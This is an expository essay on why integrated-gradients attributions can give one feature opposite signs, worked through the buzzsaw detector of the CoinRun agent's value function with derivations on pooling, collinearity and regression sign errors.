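# Why one feature can receive attributions of opposite sign when inputs are correlated

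## What the sign of an attribution means

Feature attribution techniques explain one output of a machine-learning model on one input. An attribution method divides the number the model computed among the model's features, giving each feature a share with a size and a sign. A feature is anything the model can respond to, whether an input variable such as a pixel or a detector inside the network. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the task as assigning "credit or blame", and most people read a plus sign as credit and a minus sign as blame, which is roughly right. The sign describes the model rather than the world, and it is always relative to some comparison. Both points matter when a feature has an unexpected sign.

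### An agent and its value function

The running example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The game generates every level at random, so memorizing a few routes does not help.

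The agent is a convolutional neural network, so it applies the same small detectors at every position of an image. It has no memory. At each timestep it takes one 64 by 64 pixel image and produces two outputs. The first is the policy, which gives a probability for each of nine possible actions, and the agent samples its next move from these probabilities. The second is the value function, a single number that estimates the agent's future reward from the current image. This estimate discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per timestep. Since the only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, the value function amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. It therefore depends on how far away the coin is as well as how dangerous the level is. If the coin is 100 timesteps away, even certain success has a value of only about 0.90 of the bonus.

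Hilton and colleagues divided the output of the value function among detectors in a hidden layer, not among pixels. By that layer, the network has already picked out objects such as coins and buzzsaws. Each detector is a channel, and each unit, meaning one channel at one position in the image, receives its own share of the output.

### From gradients to shares

Write $a$ for the list of activations in the hidden layer (how strongly each unit responds) and $F(a)$ for the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which the value changes when unit $i$ becomes slightly more active. A simple attribution multiplies that rate by the activation itself:

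$$a_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a)$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates multiplying the gradient by the feature value by analogy with linear models. People who work with linear models routinely multiply coefficients by feature values to debug a prediction, and the gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a coefficient.

The gradient describes the function only at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the product of gradient and input is also zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. The products can also add up to more than the output. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the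 point (1, 1), each feature receives 1, so the total is 2 while the output is 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs both faults. It needs a baseline $a'$, a reference point that stands for the absence of the features. (Their argument for having one is that people who blame a cause already compare the outcome, implicitly, with what would have happened without it.) The method then walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the unit has travelled:

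$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t\,(a - a')\big)\,dt$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the share is 1, as it should be. For the product $x_1x_2$, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) derives a share of one half for each feature.

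That the shares add up correctly is no accident. Let $g(t) = F(a' + t(a - a'))$ be the output at stage $t$ of the walk. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (a_i - a'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t(a-a')\big).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, and the right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients. So

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(a) - F(a').$$

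Researchers call this property completeness. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that, because of completeness, a positive share means a contribution to the output's rise from its baseline level and a negative share means a contribution to its fall.

For CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues set the baseline to zero activation everywhere. The formula then reduces to the activation times the average gradient, and the shares sum to the value of the observation minus $F(0)$, which they report is of the same order as the average value. They approximated the integral with ten points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 points and checking that the shares add up.

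The hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its activations are never negative. With a zero baseline, an inactive unit therefore gets an attribution of zero, and an active unit's attribution has the same sign as its average gradient. If a unit's attribution in a CoinRun map is negative, then somewhere between zero and its current activation, increasing that activation lowers the value.

Attributions can be negative because changing a feature can lower a network's output. Integrated gradients comes from an economic theory of cost-sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that deep networks don't satisfy the assumption about demand. When every feature increases from its baseline value and no increase lowers the output along the way, integrated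 gradients gives no negative attributions.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the shares, so a feature can have a positive share even when removing it would raise the output. Take $F = a_1 - 1.5\,a_1a_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The shares are +0.25 for $a_1$ and −0.75 for $a_2$, which add up to the output of −0.5. Switching off $a_1$ alone would raise the output to 0. Its share is still positive because increasing $a_1$ raises the output early on the path from the baseline, while $a_2$ is small. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared attributions with the effect of removing features, and concluded that the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly on Inception V3, a large image classifier.

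### The linear case

None of these complications arise when the model is linear. Suppose

$$F(a) = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n.$$

The gradient with respect to $a_i$ is the weight $w_i$ at every point of the path, so its average is also $w_i$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(a_i - a'_i).$$

The attribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value, so the constant $b$ has no effect. Ancona and colleagues prove that, on linear models with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, gradient times input, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, and removing one feature at a time all give the same attributions.

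As an example, take a toy value function with a coin detector $a_1$ and a buzzsaw detector $a_2$:

$$F = 0.90 + 0.02\,a_1 - 0.03\,a_2$$

When both detectors' activations are zero, the value is 0.90. On an image where $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, the coin detector's share is $0.02 \times 3 = +0.06$ and the buzzsaw detector's share is $-0.03 \times 1 = -0.03$. The two shares sum to +0.03, and the value is 0.93.

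### Weight, attribution and correlation

A person who asks whether a feature is "positive" may mean the sign of its weight, its attribution, or its correlation with the outcome. The weight is part of the model, and its sign gives the direction in which the output moves when the feature increases and all the others stay fixed. The attribution depends on the model, one input, and one baseline. The correlation depends only on the data, so computing it requires no model.

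Two quantities correlate positively when they tend to be high together and low together, and negatively when one tends to be high while the other is low. The usual measure is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and at either extreme the points lie exactly on a straight line.

Four cases are enough to show that the three signs can differ. The model $y = 2x_1 - x_2$ is the only linear model that fits the cases below perfectly. The baseline is the average case, $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 1.25$, where the output is 1.75.

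| Case | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.00 | +1.25 | −1.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +1.25 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3.00 | −1.75 | +1.25 |

Look at $x_2$. Its weight is −1, but its correlation with $y$ is about +0.75. The two disagree because $x_2$ tends to be high when $x_1$ is high, and $x_1$ lifts the outcome twice as fast as $x_2$ lowers it. In case A the attribution of $x_2$ is positive, against the sign of its weight, since having little of a harmful feature is an advantage over the average case. In case D the attribution is negative, against the sign of the correlation. (With a baseline of zero, $x_2$ would have no positive share in any of the four cases.)

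A feature's weight and its attribution can also differ in ordinary data. Molnar, in *Business Analytics*, describes a linear model of daily bicycle rentals in which temperature has a positive weight. For a 2-degree day in early 2011, the model predicts 1571 rentals, compared with an average prediction of 4504. Molnar multiplies the weight by the raw temperature and finds a low effect. Measured against the average day, the effect is negative, because warmth adds rentals in this model and that day was colder than average.

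Part of the confusion arises because papers use "attribution" for different quantities. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* calls the coefficients of a linear model its "(global) attribution", and *Robust Explainability* (2021) likewise treats the parameters of a linear model as the attributions. Ancona and colleagues call the product of weight and value "global" and the weight alone "local". They illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second investment has a much larger weight, but if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first. Below, "attribution" always means an input's share of the output, not its weight.

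The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, makes the same distinction between weight and correlation as the table. A weight, or coefficient, describes how the outcome relates to a feature while the other features stay constant, whereas a plot of the outcome against that feature lets the others vary too. The distinction matters mainly when features are correlated with one another, because a feature's weight and its correlation with the outcome can then have opposite signs. When the features are uncorrelated, a linear model fitted by least squares gives each one a weight with the same sign as its correlation with the outcome.

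Collinearity is the strong form of this, in which a linear combination of some features nearly predicts another. In the table, $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate at about 0.92, which is already substantial collinearity. It can be harder to spot among more than two features. For example, a feature that is the sum of ten independent features with equal variance correlates with each of them at only about 0.32, yet the ten together predict it exactly.

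None of the three signs shows whether a feature has a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based attributions can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and that studies rarely state those assumptions.

### Which signs count as unexpected

Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution to the value function as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news". By this description, a coin on the screen should be good news, and a buzzsaw or an enemy should be bad news. Most of their maps fit this description, but in one image the channel that detects buzzsaws has positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it.

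The expectation comes from the rules of the game, in which coins end a level in success and buzzsaws end it in failure. It is a prediction about how each object relates to the outcome in the game, which is closest to a correlation, whereas the map shows attributions. Case A of the table, one way for a harmful feature to receive a positive share, cannot occur in CoinRun because no activation can fall below the baseline of zero. An active buzzsaw unit with a positive share must therefore have a positive average gradient, which means that more activity in that unit raises the network's estimate of success on average along the path.

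## The buzzsaw detector with both signs in CoinRun

The positive buzzsaw share appears in one image, which Hilton and colleagues call cherry-picked, and in one layer of one network. The rules of the game give no reason to expect a positive share. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun as a game in which any collision with an obstacle kills the agent immediately, and a level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or has played for 1000 timesteps.

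Touching a buzzsaw is always bad, but seeing one isn't necessarily much of a setback. The trained agent fails only about 1 level in 200, and with a discount of 0.999 per timestep, a 0.5% risk of failure lowers the value about as much as a five-timestep delay. An ordinary buzzsaw therefore lowers the value only slightly on average, and anything else its position indicates about the rest of the level could matter just as much.

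### From 32,768 units to four colours

Hilton and colleagues trained the network for around 2 billion timesteps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy and the value function together. The network has five convolutional layers. Pooling layers between them merge each 2 by 2 block of positions into one, separately for each channel. The table lists the layers in order. Its grid sizes are based on the assumption that the convolutions move one position at a time and keep the size of the grid, as is usual in networks of this type.

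| Layer | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 64 × 64 | 3 |
| 1a (7 × 7 convolution) | 64 × 64 | 16 |
| Pooling | 32 × 32 | 16 |
| 2a (5 × 5 convolution) | 32 × 32 | 32 |
| **2b (5 × 5 convolution)** | 32 × 32 | 32 |
| Pooling | 16 × 16 | 32 |
| 3a (5 × 5 convolution) | 16 × 16 | 32 |
| Pooling | 8 × 8 | 32 |
| 4a (5 × 5 convolution) | 8 × 8 | 32 |
| Pooling | 4 × 4 | 32 |
| Three dense layers | none | 256, 512 and 10 units |

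The attributions start from layer 2b. Hilton and colleagues found the features of the other layers much harder to interpret, partly because they had cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object detectors in a single layer.

Layer 2b has 32 channels at each of 1,024 positions, or 32,768 units. To make the attributions for so many units readable, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play, computed the attributions for each, and put them in a table with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. NMF approximates each row as a sum of the same few patterns in varying amounts. Each pattern is a list of 32 weights, one per channel, and neither the weights nor the amounts can be negative.

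Attributions can be negative. The workaround was to split each row into its positive and negative parts and enter them as separate rows. A pattern therefore has no sign of its own. It identifies which channels belong together, and the map shows how much positive and how much negative attribution the pattern has at each position.

Most of the patterns have nearly all of their weight on one channel. So although "the buzzsaw channel" is technically a combination of channels, it is very close to being one of the network's own 32 channels. The image with the odd signs shows four patterns, each in its own colour. The researchers labelled them by hand after looking at the patches of game images that activated each one most strongly: buzzsaw obstacle (red), coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right.

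### The odd pair and the guess about it

Under the heading "Unexpected sign", Hilton and colleagues report the pair of opposite-sign attributions in the red channel, at two neighbouring positions towards the left of the image. They don't give the size of either attribution or say how often such pairs occur.

Hilton and colleagues' "best guess" at the cause is statistical collinearity, which they attribute to both how the game generates levels and how the agent behaves. The agent's behaviour matters because the training images come from its own play, so its habits can make two things appear together even if the level generator places them independently. The correlations could be visual, as between nearby pixels, or more abstract, as between coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues did not test this guess, and the open questions at the end of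 their article include what explains the strange behaviour of attribution and how far it can be trusted.

They describe two other oddities alongside it. One is sparsity. In the same image, the ten largest position–channel pairs account for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution, although four patterns at 1,024 positions make 4,096 pairs. They suggest that the network may recognize objects by small, specific configurations of pixels. For a reader of the map, sparsity means that a few large numbers carry most of the picture, and each depends on exactly which unit happened to respond. (For the full version of their interface, the researchers smoothed the attributions over nearby positions, so that the coloured area would reflect the strength. This blurs exactly the kind of detail that the odd pair consists of.)

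The other oddity appears in outlier frames, where something unusual makes the network produce extreme values. In one such frame, the value function dropped from 94% to 85% for a single timestep. The agent, drawn in gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw detector. A real buzzsaw was also on screen, but most of the effect came from the agent. Most features in this frame had a significant amount of both positive and negative attribution. In outlier frames, a significant part of the attribution also often lies outside the NMF patterns. This may be because the factorization weights every frame equally, so rare frames have little influence on the patterns. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the mixture of signs, and suggest only that features may be interacting in more complicated ways than usual.

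The outlier frames should not count as further evidence for collinearity, because a network far from its usual inputs can have mixed signs for reasons unrelated to how its features correlate in training. The buzzsaw pair is a clearer example, since Hilton and colleagues do not describe that image as an outlier.

### What the pooling layer rules out

An active unit's attribution has the same sign as its average gradient along the path from zero, so the two buzzsaw units must have average gradients of opposite sign. The architecture limits where this can happen. Hilton and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from the layers they list.

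Layer 2b feeds into a pooling layer of a type called L2 pooling. Take one channel and one 2 by 2 block of positions (a pooling cell), with activations $a_1$ to $a_4$. The pooling layer passes on a single number,

$$p = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2}.$$

Everything after this layer has access only to $p$ and to the corresponding numbers from other cells and channels. Write $G$ for the value as a function of these pooled numbers. By the chain rule,

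$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{a_i}{p}.$$

The path of integrated gradients starts at zero and scales up all the activations together. At stage $t$ the activation is $t\,a_i$ and the pooled number is $t\,p$, so the ratio $a_i/p$ stays the same all the way and comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i\cdot\frac{a_i}{p}\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial p}\,dt = \frac{a_i^2}{p^2}\left(p\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial p}\,dt\right),$$

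with $\partial G/\partial p$ evaluated at stage $t$ of the path. The expression in the large brackets is the share that the whole cell would get if the attribution started after the pooling. Each unit in the cell receives a fraction $a_i^2/p^2$ of it. The fractions are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose two units in a cell have activations of 3 and 4, the other two are inactive, and the cell's share is −0.05. Then $p = 5$, and the active units receive 9/25 and 16/25 of the share, or −0.018 and −0.032. For this share, no choice of activations would make either value positive.

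So within a pooling cell, all of a channel's nonzero attributions have the same sign, and the two buzzsaw units must lie in different cells. A row of 32 positions has 31 neighbouring pairs, of which 16 lie inside a cell and 15 straddle a boundary, so the buzzsaw pair must be one of those 15. Hilton and colleagues released their model weights and attribution code, so anyone can check this prediction.

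The derivation needs the baseline to be zero. From any other baseline, the ratio $a_i/p$ would generally change along the path, and units in one cell could have attributions of different signs. The derivation also needs the cells not to overlap, and every route from layer 2b to the value to pass through the pooling. Both conditions hold because the researchers made the pooling blocks exactly as wide as the steps between them and removed the shortcut connections that let information skip layers in the network they started from.

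The exact starting point of the attribution matters less. Non-negative activations imply that it starts after the ReLU of layer 2b, and Hilton and colleagues applied NMF to the layer's activations with no workaround for negative numbers. Starting before the ReLU would give the same result. A negative number stays negative along the whole path from zero, so the ReLU blocks it and it receives zero attribution, while a positive number passes through unchanged. If the attribution started after the pooling, each cell would be a single unit, and the restriction would hold trivially.

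The red map could show a plus beside a minus inside a single cell even if each channel obeys the rule, because the patterns have nearly all of their weight on one channel, not all of it. Suppose the red pattern is mostly channel A with a little of channel B. In one cell, A might be active at the left position with a positive share, and B at the right position with a negative share. But B has only a small weight in the pattern, so it would need a very large attribution to be visible in red. A check should use the attributions of the individual channels, before NMF and any smoothing.

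### How neighbouring cells can differ

Two neighbouring buzzsaw cells can affect the value differently, even though layer 3a applies the same small detectors at every position. A 5 by 5 detector has a separate weight for each place in its window, and some of these weights can be positive while others are negative.

Here is a toy example with a single row of cells. Let the pooled buzzsaw activations be 0, 2, 5 and 0 from left to right, with nothing on either side. A detector in the next layer compares each cell with its left neighbour by computing

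$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_j - 2p_{j-1}),$$

which gives 0, 2, 1 and 0. Let the value be 0.90 minus 0.02 times the sum of these outputs, so 0.84.

If the activation of 5 increases slightly, the third output also increases and the value goes down, so that cell's share is $-0.02 \times 5 = -0.10$. If the activation of 2 increases slightly, the second output goes up by the same amount, but the third goes down by twice as much. The sum falls and the value rises, so this cell's share is $+0.02 \times 2 = +0.04$. The two shares add up to −0.06, as completeness requires.

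Both cells belong to the buzzsaw channel, with no coin, wall or other detector involved, and the value weights all positions equally. The difference in sign comes from the ReLU, which blocks the output to the right of the stronger cell. Without the ReLU, each cell would have the same total weight in the sum and both shares would be positive. One could interpret such a detector as finding the edge of a buzzsaw or distinguishing a wide response from a narrow one.

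The dense layers at the end of the network can also treat positions differently, because they have separate weights for each square of the final 4 by 4 grid. A buzzsaw on the left of the screen could easily affect the output differently from one on the right, since the agent always appears in the centre and mostly runs to the right, so it has usually passed whatever is on the left. But each square of the final grid is 16 pixels wide, so a change of sign between neighbouring positions in layer 2b, which are 2 pixels apart, more likely arises in layers 3a and 4a.

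The toy example shows only that the architecture permits opposite signs, not why training would produce weights like these. Collinearity is one possible explanation.

### A detector is not a unit

The label "buzzsaw obstacle" describes a channel, which is a detector that the network applies at 1,024 positions, but each positive or negative attribution belongs to a unit, which is the channel at one position. A channel's label may not fit all of its units equally well. Hilton and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, where two gray squares in the top left corner of the image show the agent's velocity. The feature that responds to coins also responds to one of these squares when it is white, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so a positive attribution to the "coin" feature in that corner comes from its response to speed.

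Hilton later raised a similar doubt about one of the buzzsaw labels, in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). The researchers had named one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all of its example images contained buzzsaws. According to Hilton, the network often uses this feature for platforms with no buzzsaw on them. The examples are the images that produce the strongest responses, so they can make a feature look more specific than it is. The red feature in the odd pair is a different feature, but the researchers chose its label from the same sort of examples.

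The two units of the pair were most likely responding to the same object, or to two edges of it. Both must have been active, since an inactive unit gets no attribution. With the layer sizes in the table, each unit in layer 2b depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, and moving one position to the side shifts the patch by 2 pixels, so two units side by side share 22 of their 24 columns of pixels. A detector that depends on small configurations of pixels could still, in principle, pick up two separate details.

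Whether the detector has two signs depends on which attributions one adds together. By completeness, the shares of any group of units sum to the group's total, so in the toy example the whole buzzsaw channel has −0.06, which is the expected sign. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which extends integrated gradients to hidden neurons, often sums the results over logically related neurons in a layer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) sums each channel's contributions over all positions before looking for patterns. An analysis of that kind would combine the CoinRun pair's positive and negative attributions into one number at the first step.

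*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses a later method of Hilton's that looks for a few directions in the space of inputs instead of starting from channels or units. The directions are chosen to preserve what the output is most sensitive to, taking the covariance of the inputs into account from the start. The result is a subspace, which stays the same if the sign of a direction is reversed, so the overall sign of such a map doesn't indicate good or bad news.

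This ambiguity leaves a gap in the collinearity explanation. Collinearity is a relation among several features, but the observation concerns one detector. If the detector is the feature, the example has no other feature for it to be collinear with. The guess applies only if each unit counts as a separate feature.

Counting each unit separately is reasonable because the attributions are computed unit by unit. Two units that see nearly the same patch of the image could well be active together most of the time, which would match the suggestion about nearby pixels. The opposite signs could also arise without the two units being correlated with each other. For instance, one of them might share its attribution with a platform detector next to it and get its odd sign from that. The correlation between coins and long walls relates two different detectors, so by itself it doesn't explain why one detector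 would change sign between neighbouring cells.

Overlapping patches make a correlation plausible but don't establish one. A sharply tuned detector might respond at one position but not at the next, so neighbouring units would seldom be active together. Recording both units over many of the agent's observations would show whether they are correlated. Retraining the network from different random starting weights would then show whether the signs change while the combined effect stays about the same. Hilton and colleagues report neither experiment.

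## Collinear features and the undetermined split of credit

Hilton and colleagues illustrate their guess with a toy example about the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall both appear. Suppose the value should increase by 2% when the end becomes visible. The network could add 1% for coins and 1% for long walls, or it could add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for long walls, with a similar effect on the value.

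As a linear model, in percentage points, the example is

$$F = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2,$$

where the coin detector $a_1$ and the wall detector $a_2$ are each 1 when their object is on screen and 0 otherwise. The table shows what each choice of weights adds to $b$.

| On screen | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and long wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
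| Long wall only | +1 | −1 |

If the two objects only ever appear together, no training image falls into the last two rows, and the models agree on every image. (In practice, one object may come into view slightly before the other, so the models agree closely rather than exactly.) But with a baseline of zero, the wall's attribution is +1 in one model and −1 in the other, while the total is 2 in both. Weights of (0, 2) or (50, −48) would fit just as well. The split is undetermined because the data fix the total credit but hardly constrain how it divides between the features.

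The reasoning about the coin and the wall also applies to two neighbouring units of the buzzsaw channel that respond to the same buzzsaw. If the buzzsaw should lower the value by 2 points, the units could have −1 each, or −3 and +1. If the units were in different pooling cells, the second split would produce a map like the one Hilton and colleagues found.

### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations come from the level generator, like the one between the coin and the long wall. No change in the agent's behaviour would separate those two.

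Other correlations come from the image and the network. A buzzsaw covers many pixels, which appear and disappear together, and neighbouring units in layer 2b receive input from almost the same patch. The layer also seems to contain more than one buzzsaw detector. When Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use the main buzzsaw feature, the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the agent lost 32.20%. The edited network must therefore still have been getting information about buzzsaws from other channels, and channels that respond to the same object tend to be active together.

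The agent's own behaviour is a less obvious source of correlation. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this effect policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which of two goals gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has settled on one path for each colour it no longer needs to, because it can infer the colour from its location. The researchers trained agents with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the CoinRun agent, and then added a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. The agents' scores dropped because they could no longer choose the correct goal.

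A second example is closer to CoinRun because everything relevant is in the current observation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key. It always starts near the key, so a trained agent has the key whenever it is at the door, although the corridor's rules don't require this. A value function trained on such an agent's experience could credit the key, the location, or any mixture of the two.

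Suau explains that the problem is worse with on-policy methods such as PPO, which train only on data from the current policy. He also describes a partial remedy that many of these methods use, which is to update the policy using the advantage (the value of an action minus the average value of the situation). He proves that this reduces the weight of situations and actions that are common under the current policy, and in three simple environments the agents trained with advantages coped better with unfamiliar trajectories. The CoinRun agent's training also used advantages, but the remedy applies to policy updates. The CoinRun maps explain the value function, which the algorithm fits to the rewards that follow the images the agent visits.

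In CoinRun, if an agent always jumped at the same distance from a buzzsaw, "buzzsaw just ahead" and "moving upwards" would occur together. Hilton and colleagues do not identify any habit of this kind.

### How much the data constrain the split

When two features are always equal, $a_1 = a_2 = a$, the model becomes $F = b + (w_1 + w_2)\,a$. Its output depends only on the sum of the weights, and so does any loss computed from the output.

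Real features are rarely identical. For two standardized features (mean 0 and variance 1) with correlation $\rho$, the outputs of the models with weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) differ by $2(a_1 - a_2)$, which has variance $8(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.99$ this is 0.08, about 2% of the equal-weight model's output variance, so the two models are hard but not impossible to distinguish. At $\rho = 0$ it is 8, four times the equal-weight model's output variance at that correlation.

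How hard depends on the noise and the amount of data. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of the two features plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a researcher estimates the weights from $n$ cases by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. A general formula in O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives the variance of each estimated weight. For two standardized features it reduces to

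$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is the variance inflation factor. It is 1 for uncorrelated features and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. The errors in the two estimates are themselves correlated at $-\rho$, so when one weight comes out too high the other usually comes out too low, and the errors mostly cancel in the sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 + \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,(1+\rho)}.$$

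Let the true weights be (1, 1), with $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 1000$. The table lists standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

| $\rho$ | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of the sum | Chance that a given weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
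| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 7.07 | 0.32 | 44% |

At $\rho = 0.99$ the sum of the two estimated weights stays close to 2, so they are almost never both negative. The chance that exactly one is negative is therefore about 66%. In this example the weights usually have opposite signs, even though both features have the same positive true effect.

Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, ran such a simulation with true weights of 0.4 and 1.9, noise with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 50 cases per sample. He fitted 10,000 samples with a correlation of 0.98 between the features and 10,000 with none. The estimates of the smaller weight averaged 0.4 in both sets, but with correlated features they varied far more and often had the wrong sign. If both features have a variance of 1, the formula puts the chance of a negative estimate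 at about 44% with the correlation and 21% without it, so a weak effect in a small sample can easily get the wrong sign even without collinearity.

Vanhove doesn't consider this a defect of regression, because the confidence intervals widen to match the uncertainty. In one of his samples with strongly correlated features, the two features together clearly predicted the outcome ($p = 0.001$), but the interval for each weight included zero, so a reader can see that the individual signs shouldn't be trusted. An attribution map of a single trained network has no such intervals, so a reader can't tell from the map whether a +1 is well determined or undetermined.

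Economists met the same problem long before attribution maps existed. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) describes a regression that predicts coffee purchases from the prices of coffee and tea. The two prices move together over time, so the weight on the price of coffee can be positive, as if people bought more coffee when it cost more. Kennedy suggests replacing the two prices with their ratio, which leaves a single weight to estimate.

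But high variance accounts for only a few of the 40 examples in Kennedy's catalogue. In one of the others, a regression of house prices on floor area, bathrooms and a family room gives the family room a negative weight. The sign is correct because the weight describes adding a family room while the total floor area stays the same, which means shrinking the other rooms. Although the features are correlated, the data determine how credit is split between them, and more data would confirm the negative sign.

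Strong correlation doesn't always leave the sign in doubt either. If the noise in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the chance of a negative weight at $\rho = 0.99$ would be about 4 in a million. O'Brien compares two hypothetical analyses. The first has a variance inflation factor of 1.25, 100 cases, and features that explain 40% of the variance in the outcome. The second has an inflation factor of 20, 397 cases, and features that explain 90%. The second estimates its weight more precisely despite the much greater collinearity. A correlation of 0.99 between the two buzzsaw units would therefore not be enough to show that their signs are arbitrary.

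### Errors that more data do not remove

Sampling noise is a poor explanation for CoinRun, because the agent trained for around 2 billion timesteps. With that many independent cases, the standard error in the worked example at $\rho = 0.99$ would be about 0.0016. The chance of a negative weight would return to 33% only if the correlation were within about five billionths of 1.

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the 2 billion timesteps contain far fewer independent cases. But even if only one in a thousand counts, the standard error is 0.05, and a true weight of 1 is 20 standard errors from zero. PPO also learns from successive batches rather than fitting all the data at once, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, if collinearity explains the buzzsaw pair, the explanation has to involve something other than a shortage of data.

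Franses and Heij (2002) argue in *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* that wrong signs can come from correlations between included and omitted features, and that a researcher who finds a wrong sign should question the model before the data. Their title is too strong if it covers individual samples, since Vanhove's simulation produced many wrong signs from a correctly specified model. But they are right that, with unlimited data, a correctly specified linear model gets the signs right at any correlation below 1.

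Collinearity matters even then, because it magnifies the effect of what the model omits. Winship and Western (2016) argue that when features are nearly collinear, small errors in the specification of a model can lead to large changes in its estimates. The worked example shows by how much. Add to the outcome an influence $u$ that the model omits, and let $u$ have a covariance of $c$ with $a_1$ and of zero with $a_2$. With unlimited data, least squares gives

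$$w_1 = 1 + \frac{c}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - \frac{\rho\,c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0$ and $c = 0.04$, the weights are 1.04 and 1. At $\rho = 0.99$, the same covariance gives 3.01 and −0.99, almost exactly the split in the toy example. The omitted influence needs a standard deviation of only about 0.28, compared with 10 for the noise.

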